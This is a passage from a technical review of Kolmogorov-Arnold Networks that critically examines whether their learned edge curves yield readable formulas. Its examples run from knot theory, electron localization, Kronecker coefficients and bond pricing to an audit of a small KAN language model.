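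Both rankings could be right, because they measure different things. Write $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ for the real and imaginary parts and $\lambda$ for the longitudinal translation. DeepMind's mathematicians found that the signature closely follows a quantity called the slope:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ are both 1, so the slope is 5. Raising $\mu_i$ to 1.1 lowers the slope to 4.52, but raising $\mu_r$ to 1.1 only lowers it to 4.98. A method based on small changes would therefore rank $\mu_i$ first for this knot. But changing the sign of $\mu_r$ changes the slope from 5 to −5, and that sign can't be determined from $\mu_i$. A network therefore does worse without $\mu_r$ than without $\mu_i$.

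### Formulas for the signature

Liu and colleagues trained small KANs on the three inputs and converted them into symbolic formulas. The table compares these formulas with the slope. The last column shows how closely each formula's values follow the slope, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Origin | Form | Accuracy | $r^2$ with the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mathematicians | One fraction | 83.1% | 1 |
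| KAN of shape [3,1] | A sum of three separate curves | 62.6% | 0.897 |
| KAN of shape [3,1,1] | A tangent containing nested exponentials | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| KAN of shape [3,2,1] | Nested sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| The [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | One fraction | 82.8% | 0.997 |
| One [3,1] KAN divided by another | One fraction, without $\mu_i$ | 77.8% | 0.977 |

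The [3,2,1] KAN learned the right function but did not represent it in a readable way. Its automatic formula computes nearly the same thing as the human one and is slightly more accurate, but it has more than twenty fitted constants, so a reader would be unlikely to notice a simple fraction in it.

Liu and colleagues got something close to the human formula only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. Rescaled to have the same numerator as the slope, their formula is

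$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{0.65\,\mu_i + 1.27\,\mu_r^2 + 0.74\,\mu_i^2}$$

The denominator has an extra term, and its two squared terms have different coefficients, whereas those in the slope have equal ones. As described, this step requires only the trained network's predictions and gives the KAN's edge curves no special role, so one could fit the same kind of fraction to an MLP.

For the last formula, the researchers guessed that the answer was a fraction and trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator. The result left out $\mu_i$, although both networks had access to it, and scored about five percentage points lower than the slope. The formula is simpler than one might have expected to work, but it started from the researchers' guess about its form.

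### Searching without a target

DeepMind's researchers had to decide to predict the signature. With 18 invariants, including the signature, there are $2^{18} - 2 = 262{,}142$ ways to choose which ones to predict from the others. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by looking for any relation of the form

$$g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \cdots + g_{18}(x_{18}) = 0$$

The researchers made false examples by shuffling each invariant separately among the knots, which kept each invariant's range of values but broke any relations between the invariants. They then trained KANs of shape [18,1,1] to output 1 for real knots and 0 for false ones. The last curve was fixed as a bell shape peaking at zero, so a network could recognise real knots if the curves it learned added up to about zero for them. The training also included a penalty that favoured using few invariants.

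The researchers trained 200 networks, using 100 seeds and two penalty strengths. The networks fell into three groups:

- The first group found the dependence of the signature on the meridional and longitudinal translations.
- The second found three curves that looked like logarithms, which gave a formula for the cusp volume, another geometric invariant.
- The third found two similar curves with opposite signs, for the injectivity radius and the length of a short closed path around the knot.

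The curves in the third group suggested that the length was proportional to the radius, but a scatter plot showed only that the length is at most twice the radius. Mathematicians already knew this inequality, and the cusp-volume formula follows from the definition. Liu and colleagues wrote that "we have not discovered anything new yet".

They give the cusp-volume relation as $V = \mu_r\lambda$, which appears to be a mistake. The cusp volume is half the area of the parallelogram formed by the two translations, which has base $\lambda$ and height $\mu_i$, so the volume is $\tfrac12\lambda\mu_i$. The real part $\mu_r$ is negative for some knots, which would give them a negative volume and leave $\mu_r$ without a logarithm. If the software's labels for the two parts were swapped in this experiment, the labels in the earlier ranking may need checking too.

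The relation between $V$, $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ also makes the KAN's curves harder to interpret, because the uniqueness theorem for networks with one hidden node does not apply when the inputs partly determine one another. The relation may also explain why one of the formulas could omit $\mu_i$, since $\lambda$ contains some of the same information.

The search used many seeds, so the three relations are more convincing than curves from a single run. But the trainable layer is an additive model, so researchers could train any other additive model with flexible curves against shuffled data in the same way.

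### Finding where electrons become trapped

An electron in a regular crystal can spread through the whole material. Irregularities can trap it in a small region, an effect called Anderson localization. In some materials, an electron's energy determines whether it is trapped, and the boundary between trapped and spread-out states is called a mobility edge.

Liu and colleagues simulated three one-dimensional models whose mobility edges physicists had already derived exactly. They trained KANs to classify states as localized or extended, then tried to read the boundary between the two from the trained networks. They describe the process through Alice, the imaginary user from their symbolification example, now a new PhD student. In all three models, $E$ is the energy and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the material's varying electric potential.

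In the first, the mosaic model, the potential acts only at regularly spaced sites. Alice assumes the boundary has the form $\lambda = h(E)$. She fixes the edge from $\lambda$ as a straight line and the final curve as a sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. Training then has to find only $h$, and the result closely matches the known boundary. This KAN is a logistic regression with one flexible curve, so statisticians could have fitted it without a neural network.

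#### A formula that almost rounds to the right answer

The second model, called the generalized Aubry–André model, has two more inputs. One of them, $\alpha$, controls the shape of the potential, and the other, $\varphi$, shifts it sideways. Alice trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN to an accuracy of 98.7%. She sees that the network ignores $\varphi$ and that nearly all the remaining curves look like straight lines or parabolas. She therefore allows the software to choose only those two kinds of function. The accuracy becomes 98.9% according to the text of the paper, or 99.0% according to its table. After dividing the automatic formula by 22.565, so that $\lambda$ has the same coefficient in both, the true boundary and the automatic one are

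$$\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$$

$$0.07E^2 + 0.93\alpha E + 0.03E + 0.16\alpha^2 + 0.04\alpha + 2\lambda - 2.41 = 0$$

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could cross out the small terms and round the other coefficients to small whole numbers, which would bring her close to the truth. But the result depends on how she scales the equation before rounding. With the scale used here, she gets $0.93\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2.41$, which rounds to the correct formula, $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2$. If she instead divides the original formula by 21.06 to make the coefficient of $\alpha E$ equal 1, she gets $\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59$, which rounds to $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 3$. When $\alpha = 0$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 1$ in the correct formula and at $\lambda = 1.5$ in the other.

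Alice could test both formulas on the data and keep the better one. The KAN gave her a useful starting point by showing that $\varphi$ doesn't matter and that a product of $\alpha$ and $E$ does. An attribution method could also have shown that an MLP's output doesn't depend on $\varphi$, but finding the product would have taken another step.

#### When the right function lowers the accuracy

In the third model, a modified Aubry–André model, an electron can jump to distant sites, and an input called $p$ controls how quickly the strength of these jumps falls with distance. The true boundary is

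$$E + e^p - \lambda\cosh p = 0$$

where $\cosh p$ is the average of $e^p$ and $e^{-p}$. The table shows what Alice tries and how accurately each version classifies the states.

| What Alice does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN | about 75% |
| Trains a [4,3,1,1] KAN | 98.4% |
| Lets the software turn that network into a formula | 97.1% |
| Prunes the [4,3,1,1] KAN to [4,2,1,1] instead | 97.7% |
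| Replaces the curves that don't depend on $p$ with lines and parabolas | 97.7% |
| Replaces the remaining curves with cosh | 96.9% |
| Replaces the remaining curves with parabolas instead | 95.4% |

The true formula scores 98.6%, so the [4,3,1,1] KAN had located the boundary almost as well as possible. Extracting a readable formula from it was much harder. The fully automatic formula contains nested sines, arctangents, an exponential and a hyperbolic tangent. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the KAN paper, told Quanta Magazine that interpretability means getting "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". The true formula easily meets that standard, unlike the automatic one.

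Even when Alice correctly guesses cosh, she does not recover the true equation. Her formula applies cosh to $0.11p + 0.4$ and to $0.53p + 0.16$, and it omits the term $e^p$. The guess also lowers the accuracy from 97.7% to 96.9%, or to 96.6% according to the paper's table. At 97.7%, the software could represent the dependence on $p$ with a hyperbolic tangent and a sine, neither of which appears in the true formula. If Alice didn't know the answer and judged only by accuracy, she would have reason to reject cosh.

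Quanta Magazine wrote that no MLP had ever found such a boundary and its formula. Liu and colleagues did not test this claim, because they did not train an MLP on the localization data. They also don't report trying symbolic regression on it. A person who already knew the physics guided the search at each important step, and the KAN made it easy to try that person's ideas.

### Which inputs later networks used

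Later studies often look for important inputs instead of reading the shapes of the curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* compared how well the two kinds of network predict whether a Kronecker coefficient is zero. Each coefficient depends on three partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number $n$ as a sum. The networks received each partition as a list of numbers. For example, the partition 3 + 2 + 1 of the number 6 is written as (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0).

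*Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* applied gradient attribution to a small ReLU MLP and found that the first and last few entries of each list mattered most. The KAN relied mainly on the first half. The introduction describes the two methods as agreeing, but the results section reports this difference.

The researchers confirmed that classifiers could reach an accuracy of around 85% with either network's set of entries, so neither set is the only one that can be used to predict the answer. The entries of a partition must add up to $n$ and never increase from left to right, so some of them largely determine the others. If the first three entries for $n = 6$ are 3, 2 and 1, the rest must be zero. A dark edge in the KAN therefore shows what that network used, but another network could do equally well without it.

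The same caution applies to Dai, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension*, who studied particles that repel one another on an irregular chain of 16 sites. Weak disorder lets the particles share energy throughout the chain, and strong disorder prevents this. The researchers wanted to find the boundary at each energy. They trained a [4,5,1] KAN on four quantities that physicists already use to distinguish the two phases:

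- the inverse participation ratio, which measures how concentrated a state is
- the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out it is
- a measure of how strongly neighbouring states mix
- the average ratio between neighbouring gaps in the energy levels

Dai and colleagues ranked the edges by importance and concluded that the entropy and the participation ratio had the most influence. Of the nine first-layer edges above their threshold, four came from the entropy and three from the participation ratio. But these two quantities measure nearly the same thing. If a state is spread evenly over $M$ possible arrangements of the particles, its participation ratio is $1/M$ and its entropy is $\ln M$, so the entropy is exactly minus the logarithm of the participation ratio. A network could therefore shift weight between them without changing its predictions much.

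The paper also defines an edge's score in a way that can't be right, as the average size of the gradient of the error with respect to the edge's output. Because a KAN node adds its incoming values, every edge into the same node would have the same score. But the reported scores for the four edges into one hidden node range from 0.00005 to 0.19. The reported scores fit the attribution scores from *KAN 2.0* much better, since the scores of the edges into each node add up to slightly more than the node's own score.

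Dai and colleagues checked the boundary by training a convolutional network on all 12,870 probabilities for each state and by redrawing the boundary using the participation ratio alone. The KAN and the convolutional network gave nearly identical maps, and both placed the change at a disorder strength of about 2.8. The KAN trained about ten times faster than the convolutional network, but it had only four inputs. The researchers did not train an MLP on the same four inputs, so the comparison doesn't show what the edge functions contributed.

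Both networks trained only on very weak and very strong disorder, where they were right more than 99.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about which quantities are reliable near the boundary. When the researchers trained a separate KAN on each quantity, the KANs for the entropy and the mixing measure placed the boundary at stronger disorder than the other two did. That experiment was more informative than the importance scores, and it would work with any classifier.

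### A rule from a single curve

The Kronecker study also produced a much simpler result. One of its researchers had previously devised the b-loading, a score from 0 to 100 that is high for partitions very different from most others. For $n = 6$, the partition (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0, and (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 100. The single-edge KANs described in the previous section took the sum of the three partitions' b-loadings as their input.

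Each edge curve fell steadily over most of the range and crossed zero near the average total. This suggests a simple rule of predicting a non-zero coefficient when the total is below average. For $n = 14$, where the average is about 72, the rule is right about 83% of the time, compared with 67% for always predicting a non-zero coefficient.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a new finding from reading a KAN. The general trend was already known, because earlier work had found a lower cutoff below which the coefficient is never zero. The new part is that the average works as an approximate boundary for each problem size from 6 to 14. The researchers checked its accuracy but had no proof, and they left open why it works.

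The researchers reached a similar rule by reading an MLP they had trained, which had seven hidden neurons and 22 parameters. They saw that three neurons could never switch on, because their incoming weights were negative and the total score is never negative. They then tried smaller networks and found that logistic regression was enough. It put the boundary at about 85 for $n = 14$, while the best cutoff was near 80, with an accuracy of about 85%.

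They also trained a larger MLP and used the symbolic-regression program PySR to find a formula for its output. It returned

$$\left[\cos\left(\sqrt{\cos\big(\sin^2(\log b^2)\big)}+\cos(\log b)\right)\right]^3$$

where $b$ is the total score. This was also about 83% accurate, but it is much harder to understand than a cutoff. In this case, plotting the curve was clearly more helpful than asking for a formula. Any method that fits one curve to one input could have provided that plot.

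The simple rule also leaves out much of the problem. A KAN with two hidden layers reached 89% accuracy for $n = 12$ using the full partitions, and a transformer reached 99.42%. The researchers can explain the b-loading rule, but they don't know how the transformer does so much better.

### Formulas whose ingredients people chose

Some researchers make the formulas simpler by giving the network more of the answer. Slote, Fish and Bollt (2026), in *KANDy*, use a single wide KAN layer to look for the equations of systems that change over time. They supply combinations of the measured quantities as additional inputs. For example, one equation of the Lorenz system, a famous model of chaotic motion, is

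$$\frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

If the inputs include the product $xy$, the KAN can represent this equation with only two straight lines. The resulting model is additive, so its curves are easy to read, but someone had to think of including $xy$.

Slote and colleagues argue that deep KANs are not enough for this task. Their stronger objection is that when a KAN applies one learned function to the result of another, the true equation can be hard to see even if the predictions are accurate. They also object that functions of one variable can't represent a product such as $xy$, which isn't true in general because the [2,2,1] networks in the previous section compute $xy$ exactly.

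Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, started with even more prior knowledge. A catastrophe bond pays investors interest, but they can lose their money if disaster losses pass an agreed threshold. Seow simulated 100,000 prices from a standard mathematical model and used an existing formula to approximate each bond's price. The KAN learned only a correction to that formula.

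Seow allowed five kinds of function: straight lines, squares, cubes, exponentials and the normal distribution's cumulative curve $\Phi$, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The approximate price already used $\Phi$ to estimate the chance that losses stay below the threshold. After pruning and symbolification, the correction had the form

$$\text{a weighted sum of the inputs} - 17.816\,\Phi(z) + 17.761$$

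$$z = -0.054x_1 - 0.741x_2 + 1.715x_3 + 2.023x_4 - 2.204x_5 + 9.213$$

The inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the interest rate, the frequency of catastrophes, the logarithm of the loss threshold, the number of coupon payments and the time until the bond matures. Seow rescaled each one so that its average is zero.

On 90,000 simulated bonds not used in training, the final prices were off by 0.483% on average. Most of that accuracy seems to come from the original approximation, because the new formula explained only 4.2% of the variation in the approximation's errors on the test data. Seow doesn't report the approximation's accuracy without the correction, so we can't tell how much the KAN helped.

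The $\Phi$ term seems to correct the original approximation where it works badly. For a bond with average inputs, $z$ is 9.2 and $\Phi(z)$ is almost exactly 1, so the term is effectively constant. It matters mainly for unusual combinations, such as a low threshold, a long maturity and no coupons. Seow interprets the term as the chance that losses stay below the threshold, given the threshold, the maturity and the coupons. That reading is less natural because the number of coupon payments has the second-largest weight in $z$ but can't affect whether a disaster happens.

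The formula had one practical advantage over the KAN it came from. The true price should fall as catastrophes become more frequent, and the formula's predicted price fell smoothly, while the KAN's wobbled slightly. Seow found this by plotting predicted prices against the inputs, which works for any model. The plots for interest rates used a threshold of $5 billion, although the training data started at $7 billion, so they also tested how the models behaved outside the training range.

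An MLP with four hidden layers was more accurate than either the original KAN or the formula, with an average error of 0.378%, compared with 0.403% for the original KAN. Seow presents the formula's extra error as a trade-off for readability. But the formula applies a fixed S-shaped function to a weighted sum, as an MLP neuron does, so it is equivalent to an MLP with one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output. Seow could have trained that network from the start.

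## Inspecting nearly a million edges in a language model

Most of the networks in the previous section had a few dozen curves, so one person could look at all of them. Alves and Vicente tried to inspect a language model with 884,736 curves. They reconstructed every edge function in its feed-forward blocks, measured the curves by computer, and compared them with those of untrained networks.

The model has six layers. In each one, attention moves information between tokens, and a KAN block then turns the 384 numbers for each token into 384 new ones. Each block has 384 × 384 edges, which makes 884,736 across the six layers. At grid size 2, each edge has five spline coefficients and a weight for its SiLU term, so the edges hold about 5.3 million of the model's 9.8 million parameters. Alves and Vicente trained the model on GuppyLM, a collection of 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot with the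 personality of a fish. The vocabulary is only 2,393 tokens.

### Measuring curves by computer

Looking at every plot for ten seconds would take about 2,460 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Alves and Vicente instead evaluated each curve at 200 points across its grid and calculated summary scores. A curve's activity is its typical size over those points (the root mean square), and an edge counts as inactive if its activity is 0.01 or less. Alves, in *KAN for Language Models*, a set of slides about the project, gives the formula for the nonlinearity score:

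$$\text{NLS}(f) = \frac{\lVert f - f_{\text{lin}} \rVert}{\lVert f \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

Here $f$ is the list of 200 values and $f_{\text{lin}}$ is a straight line fitted to them. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A straight line scores 0, and the parabola $x^2$ between −1 and 1 scores about 0.67.

With a cutoff of 0.1, 87.8% of the edges were nonlinear. Only 0.4% were inactive. In a repeat with three seeds, the share of nonlinear edges fell from 97.3% at a cutoff of 0.05 to 66.8% at 0.2.

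The score also depends on a curve's height, which is partly arbitrary, as the previous sections showed. Adding 3 to $x^2$ doesn't change its shape, but it increases the denominator enough to lower the score from 0.67 to 0.09, so the edge would count as linear.

The median score was 0.281 for KAN edges and 0.268 for the one-input probes of an MLP version, described earlier. The paper gives 0.282 for the MLP's first layer alone, so it isn't clear that KAN edges are more nonlinear. Alves's slides also describe different sampling ranges, from −2 to 2 for the MLP probes and over the edges' own grids for the KAN. A plain SiLU curve scores 0.23 between −1 and 1 but 0.34 between −2 and 2, so the choice of range can change a score by more than the difference between the KAN edge and MLP probe medians.

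Alves and Vicente still hold that KAN edges have an advantage, for reasons that don't depend on the curves being more nonlinear. A KAN edge's curve is exact whatever the other inputs are, while an MLP probe holds only when the other 383 inputs are zero. One can also delete a KAN edge, whereas an MLP has no single part that corresponds to a probe. They are right, but both differences follow from the network's design and would be equally true before training.

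### The same scores before training

Alves and Vicente used two further measures. One was the number of basic shapes the curves share. To find it, they used functional principal component analysis, which identifies the shapes whose mixtures best reproduce a layer's curves. Four shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation.

The other measure is whether a simple formula can replace a curve. They tried to fit each of the 50 most active edges with a library of six smooth functions, counting a match if $R^2$ was at least 0.99. More than 90% matched. The percentages they report are consistent with taking 50 edges from each of the six layers, which would be 300 edges, or 0.03% of the total, so the result doesn't show that most of the model's edges have simple formulas.

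They then repeated the audit on models trained on BabyLM, a standard collection of about 10 million words of language like that which children encounter. These models had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and learned to predict every token, whereas the GuppyLM models learned to predict only the chatbot's replies. The table also includes an untrained network with random spline coefficients.

| Measure | GuppyLM, trained | BabyLM, trained | BabyLM, untrained |
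|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear edges | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive edges | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variation captured by four shapes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Most active edges with a simple formula | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The trained models' figures agree closely, and Alves and Vicente conclude that the audit's results are not specific to the fish chatbot. But the untrained network has almost the same figures in the first four rows. Its edges are nonlinear just as often, so the 87.8% figure isn't evidence that training made the edges nonlinear.

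Alves and Vicente make the same point about the four shapes. At grid size 2 there are only six functions to mix, so four shapes will capture nearly everything whatever the coefficients are. An earlier draft gave a lower figure for untrained networks, which they withdrew because they could not reproduce it at this grid size.

Only the formula fits changed substantially with training. The rise from 64% to 93% is good evidence that training made the most active curves simpler, but nearly two thirds of the most active random curves already matched a formula.

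### What happens on a finer grid

To find out how much the coarse grid mattered, Alves and Vicente trained the same model with finer grids. They trained the finer-grid models for longer, up to 16,000 steps. Validation loss in the table is the average of $-\ln p$ on fresh text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct next token. A lower loss is better.

| Grid size | Validation loss | Most active edges with a simple formula | Four shapes, trained | Four shapes, untrained |
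|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% | 65% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1% | 62% | Not reported |

The share of edges with a simple formula falls from 97% to 18.7% once the grid has five intervals, a common default. Alves and Vicente conclude that claims about readable edges should be limited to KANs with small grids. In the last two columns, training makes no difference at grid size 5, but at grid size 10 the trained curves have somewhat more in common than random ones.

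They describe the losses at grid sizes 2, 5 and 10 as comparable and therefore attribute the decline to the extra flexibility of the curves. However, the loss at grid size 10 is 0.083 higher than at grid size 2. That is about seven times the gap between the grid-2 KAN and an ordinary MLP, a difference they treat as significant. The finer models may have rougher curves partly because they trained badly. Refining a coarse grid in stages, as Liu and colleagues originally did, might produce smoother curves. The sweep also doesn't report how often untrained curves match a formula at grid sizes 5 and 10, so it doesn't show whether training still simplifies the curves at those sizes.

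The coarsest grid, size 2, gave both the simplest curves and the best predictions, which is a fair argument for using it instead of the finer grids. But anyone who chooses it has decided in advance that the curves will look simple.

Simple curves are easier to find in smaller problems. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) trained small KANs to solve five differential equations and matched each edge to a basic function. Between 65% and 95% of the edges matched with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Edges that matched less well were nearly constant and contributed little. Low activity doesn't explain the poor matches in the language model, where the edges that failed to match at grid sizes 5 and 10 were among the most active.

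### Pruning edges and neurons

The activity scores were useful for pruning. Alves and Vicente ranked all 884,736 edges by activity and found that setting the lowest 20–25% to zero raised the validation loss by less than 0.005.

They then removed the same fractions of hidden neurons from the MLP version. The table gives the validation loss after each cut.

| Share removed | KAN edges, by activity | KAN edges, at random | MLP neurons, by activation | MLP neurons, at random |
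|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.290 | 0.480 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

The KAN's loss rose slightly less than the MLP's at each level of pruning, but the MLP started from a lower loss. The MLP predicted about as well with 30% of its neurons removed as the intact KAN did. Alves and Vicente conclude that tolerance of pruning is not unique to KANs.

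When up to 30% of the MLP's neurons were removed, removing them at random did slightly less damage than removing those with the smallest activations, so a better way of scoring neurons might close the remaining gap. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights gave a loss of 2.253 at 50% removal, so a comparison with that method alone would have made the KAN look far better.

Alves and Vicente point out that their KAN ranking needs no data, because it uses only the reconstructed curves. The data still affects the ranking indirectly, since the software moves the grids during training to fit the values that reach them. Activity also shares a weakness with the original magnitude score, because an edge with a large constant output ranks highly.

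Pruning doesn't make the model readable either. After removing a quarter of the edges, 663,552 remain.

### The best predictors had fewer curves

Alves and Vicente also tested whether KAN blocks make good language models. Several of their alternatives keep the two weight matrices of an ordinary MLP block and replace its fixed nonlinear functions with learned ones, rather than putting a separate function on every connection. They divide the values into eight groups, and the values in each group share one function. Each block applies such functions twice, so the whole model has 96 distinct curves.

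One of these variants uses Chebyshev polynomials, and another, GR-KAN, uses rational functions (ratios of polynomials). A third, MLPEdge, keeps a readable function on every connection but builds it from a tiny neural network instead of a spline. The table compares them on GuppyLM. SwiGLU is an MLP with gated neurons.

| Feed-forward block | Learned curves | Validation loss | Training time | Time to generate a reply |
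|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLP | 0 | 0.2763 | 600 s | 321 ms |
| Ordinary MLP | 0 | 0.2770 | 562 s | 309 ms |
| Grouped polynomials | 96 | 0.2770 | 1,246 s | 550 ms |
| GR-KAN | 96 | 0.2780 | 826 s | 381 ms |
| MLPEdge | 884,736 | 0.2862 | 764 s | 536 ms |
| Spline KAN | 884,736 | 0.2883 | 1,085 s | 613 ms |

The two variants that came close to the MLPs are the ones without a separate function on every connection. The spline KAN had 9.8 million parameters, fewer than the others' total of about 11.6 million, but MLPEdge had as many as the MLPs and still did worse. A person could look through the 96 curves of a grouped model in an hour, but each block also contains about 1.2 million ordinary weights, and the second set of curves acts on weighted sums of all 384 inputs, as an MLP neuron does. These models therefore lose the property that made the audit possible.

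GuppyLM may be too easy a dataset to distinguish the designs well, because every model in the table predicts the next token almost perfectly. Alves and Vicente trained four designs on BabyLM, which is harder, using ten random seeds for each design. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

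| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLP | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Grouped polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| GR-KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The ordinary MLP now has the highest loss, but it isn't consistently worse at grammar. GR-KAN beat it by 0.7 points on the main test and lost by 0.4 on the supplement. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, all four designs were at chance. On a faster version of BLiMP, the most readable models, the spline KAN and MLPEdge, scored about 59%, compared with about 63% for these four designs.

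The grouped polynomial model needs less than 1% more arithmetic than the MLP but runs much more slowly. On an Apple M4 Pro, its feed-forward block took 20.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.1 for the MLP's. Matrix multiplications took 2.0 milliseconds in both, and evaluating the learned functions took nearly all the rest of the grouped model's time. Compiling the code halved the time. On an Nvidia A6000, without compiling, the block was 5.5 times slower than the MLP's. Alves and Vicente think purpose-built GPU code is needed to close the gap.

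Larger models did not help the KAN family. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, MLPEdge at 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, reached a perplexity of 20.96, while an MLP of the same size reached 16.58. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. GR-KAN at 286 million parameters also did worse than a SwiGLU model after the same number of training steps, and it processed about 290,000 tokens per second, compared with 508,000 for the MLP. These were single runs with limited training, so they don't rule out a better result.

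*Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues, 2026) also lists KANs among the alternatives that nobody has shown to match MLPs across a range of language models. The paper proposes a competitor to both KANs and MLPs, but Alves and Vicente's results support it on this point.

### Curves that keep their starting shapes

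The untrained controls show that some properties of the curves come from initialisation. In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, the October 2026 study mentioned earlier, Čadež, Lee and Kim tracked this during training, using several kinds of KAN and increasingly large datasets. The tasks were recognising images and estimating magnets' physical properties from simulated pictures, so the results may not carry over to language.

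The polynomial KAN in that study, Gottlieb-KAN, begins with edges that are scaled copies of nearly the same curve, some upside down. When the researchers divided each trained curve by its largest value and ignored its sign, the curves in a layer almost coincided. This was still true when wider hidden layers gave the network nearly five times as many edges.

For the magnets, they measured the variety of shapes with an effective rank. This is the exponential of the entropy used earlier for pruning, calculated here from each basic shape's share of the variation. If all the curves are multiples of one shape, the rank is 1. On average over ten training runs, the rank stayed close to 1 in every layer while the prediction error fell by several orders of magnitude, so the network was learning mainly by changing the sizes of its curves.

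If every edge in a layer is a multiple of the same curve, so that $\phi_{j,i}(x) = a_{j,i}\,\phi(x)$, the layer computes

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_i a_{j,i}\,\phi(x_{l,i})$$

This is what an MLP does when it applies a fixed nonlinear function and then takes weighted sums. The numbers $a_{j,i}$ contain what the layer has learned, so plotting the edges would add little to a table of weights, as with a ReLU network translated into a KAN.

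The paper's abstract describes the curves as developing from nearly straight lines "toward stable, interpretable symbolic forms" as the dataset grows, but the results for Gottlieb-KAN don't show this.

Another variant, BSRBF-KAN, combines splines with bell-shaped functions, and its edges varied widely. Because there are so many of them, the researchers warned, as quoted earlier, that edge-by-edge analysis is impractical at scale. They also consider it impractical to find a separate formula for every Gottlieb-KAN edge.

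They also found that the splines in BSRBF-KAN and a similar network had little influence, and they attribute this to data with values concentrated around two levels. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, are black or white. If an edge receives only those two values, the shape of its curve between them has no effect on the predictions, and a bend there may be left over from the starting values. Plotting the distribution of incoming values under each curve would help readers avoid reading meaning into such bends.

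### What the curves don't explain about language

Suppose an edge in the fourth layer of the fish chatbot has a clear S-shaped curve. The audit evaluates curves over their grids without running text through the model, so it doesn't show which words affect the edge's input or how later layers use its output. An edge with this curve could help with grammar or with facts about fish tanks, or it could have no useful function.

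The inputs are harder to interpret than they look because each one depends on all 384 of a token's numbers. In Alves's slides, each KAN block comes after layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of those numbers from each one and divides by their standard deviation. For a token with only four numbers, 3, 1, −1 and −3, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the first number becomes 1.34. If the last number changes to −9, the first becomes 0.99, although it was 3 both times. An edge's curve is still exact, but its horizontal axis is this normalised value rather than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

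The audit also leaves out attention, which has about 3.5 million parameters in this model. Each KAN block processes one token at a time, so if a verb has to agree with a subject five words earlier, attention must bring information about the subject to the later position. The curves may help use that information, but they can't show where it came from.

Even within one block, a single output is the sum of 384 curves, so one curve can rise while the others fall by the same total amount, leaving the output unchanged. The output then joins the residual stream and passes through later attention and KAN layers, where its effect depends on the rest of the text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes all the readable components it covers, including KAN edges, as "units of analysis rather than complete explanations of the model's mechanism".

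The survey proposes five tests for an explanation of a model's behaviour:

- whether importance scores match the measured effects of changing the parts
- how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for
- whether the findings hold up under different seeds, settings and wordings
- whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use the explanation

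Alves and Vicente make the most progress on the third. They found that their summary scores were stable across seeds and two collections of text, but they did not match individual edges between models. Their pruning experiment is relevant to the first, since edges with low activity were less important on average, but it measured the effect on all predictions together. To explain how the model handles agreement, for example, researchers would need to identify edges whose removal damages agreement and leaves other abilities mostly intact. Alves and Vicente acknowledge that claims about circuits would need separate interventions.

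### Attempts to connect edges with words

Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tried to connect edges with meaning in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of a transformer with KAN layers whose edges are polynomials and trained the resulting model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its validation loss was 2.89, nearly the same as that of a GPT-2 model with more parameters.

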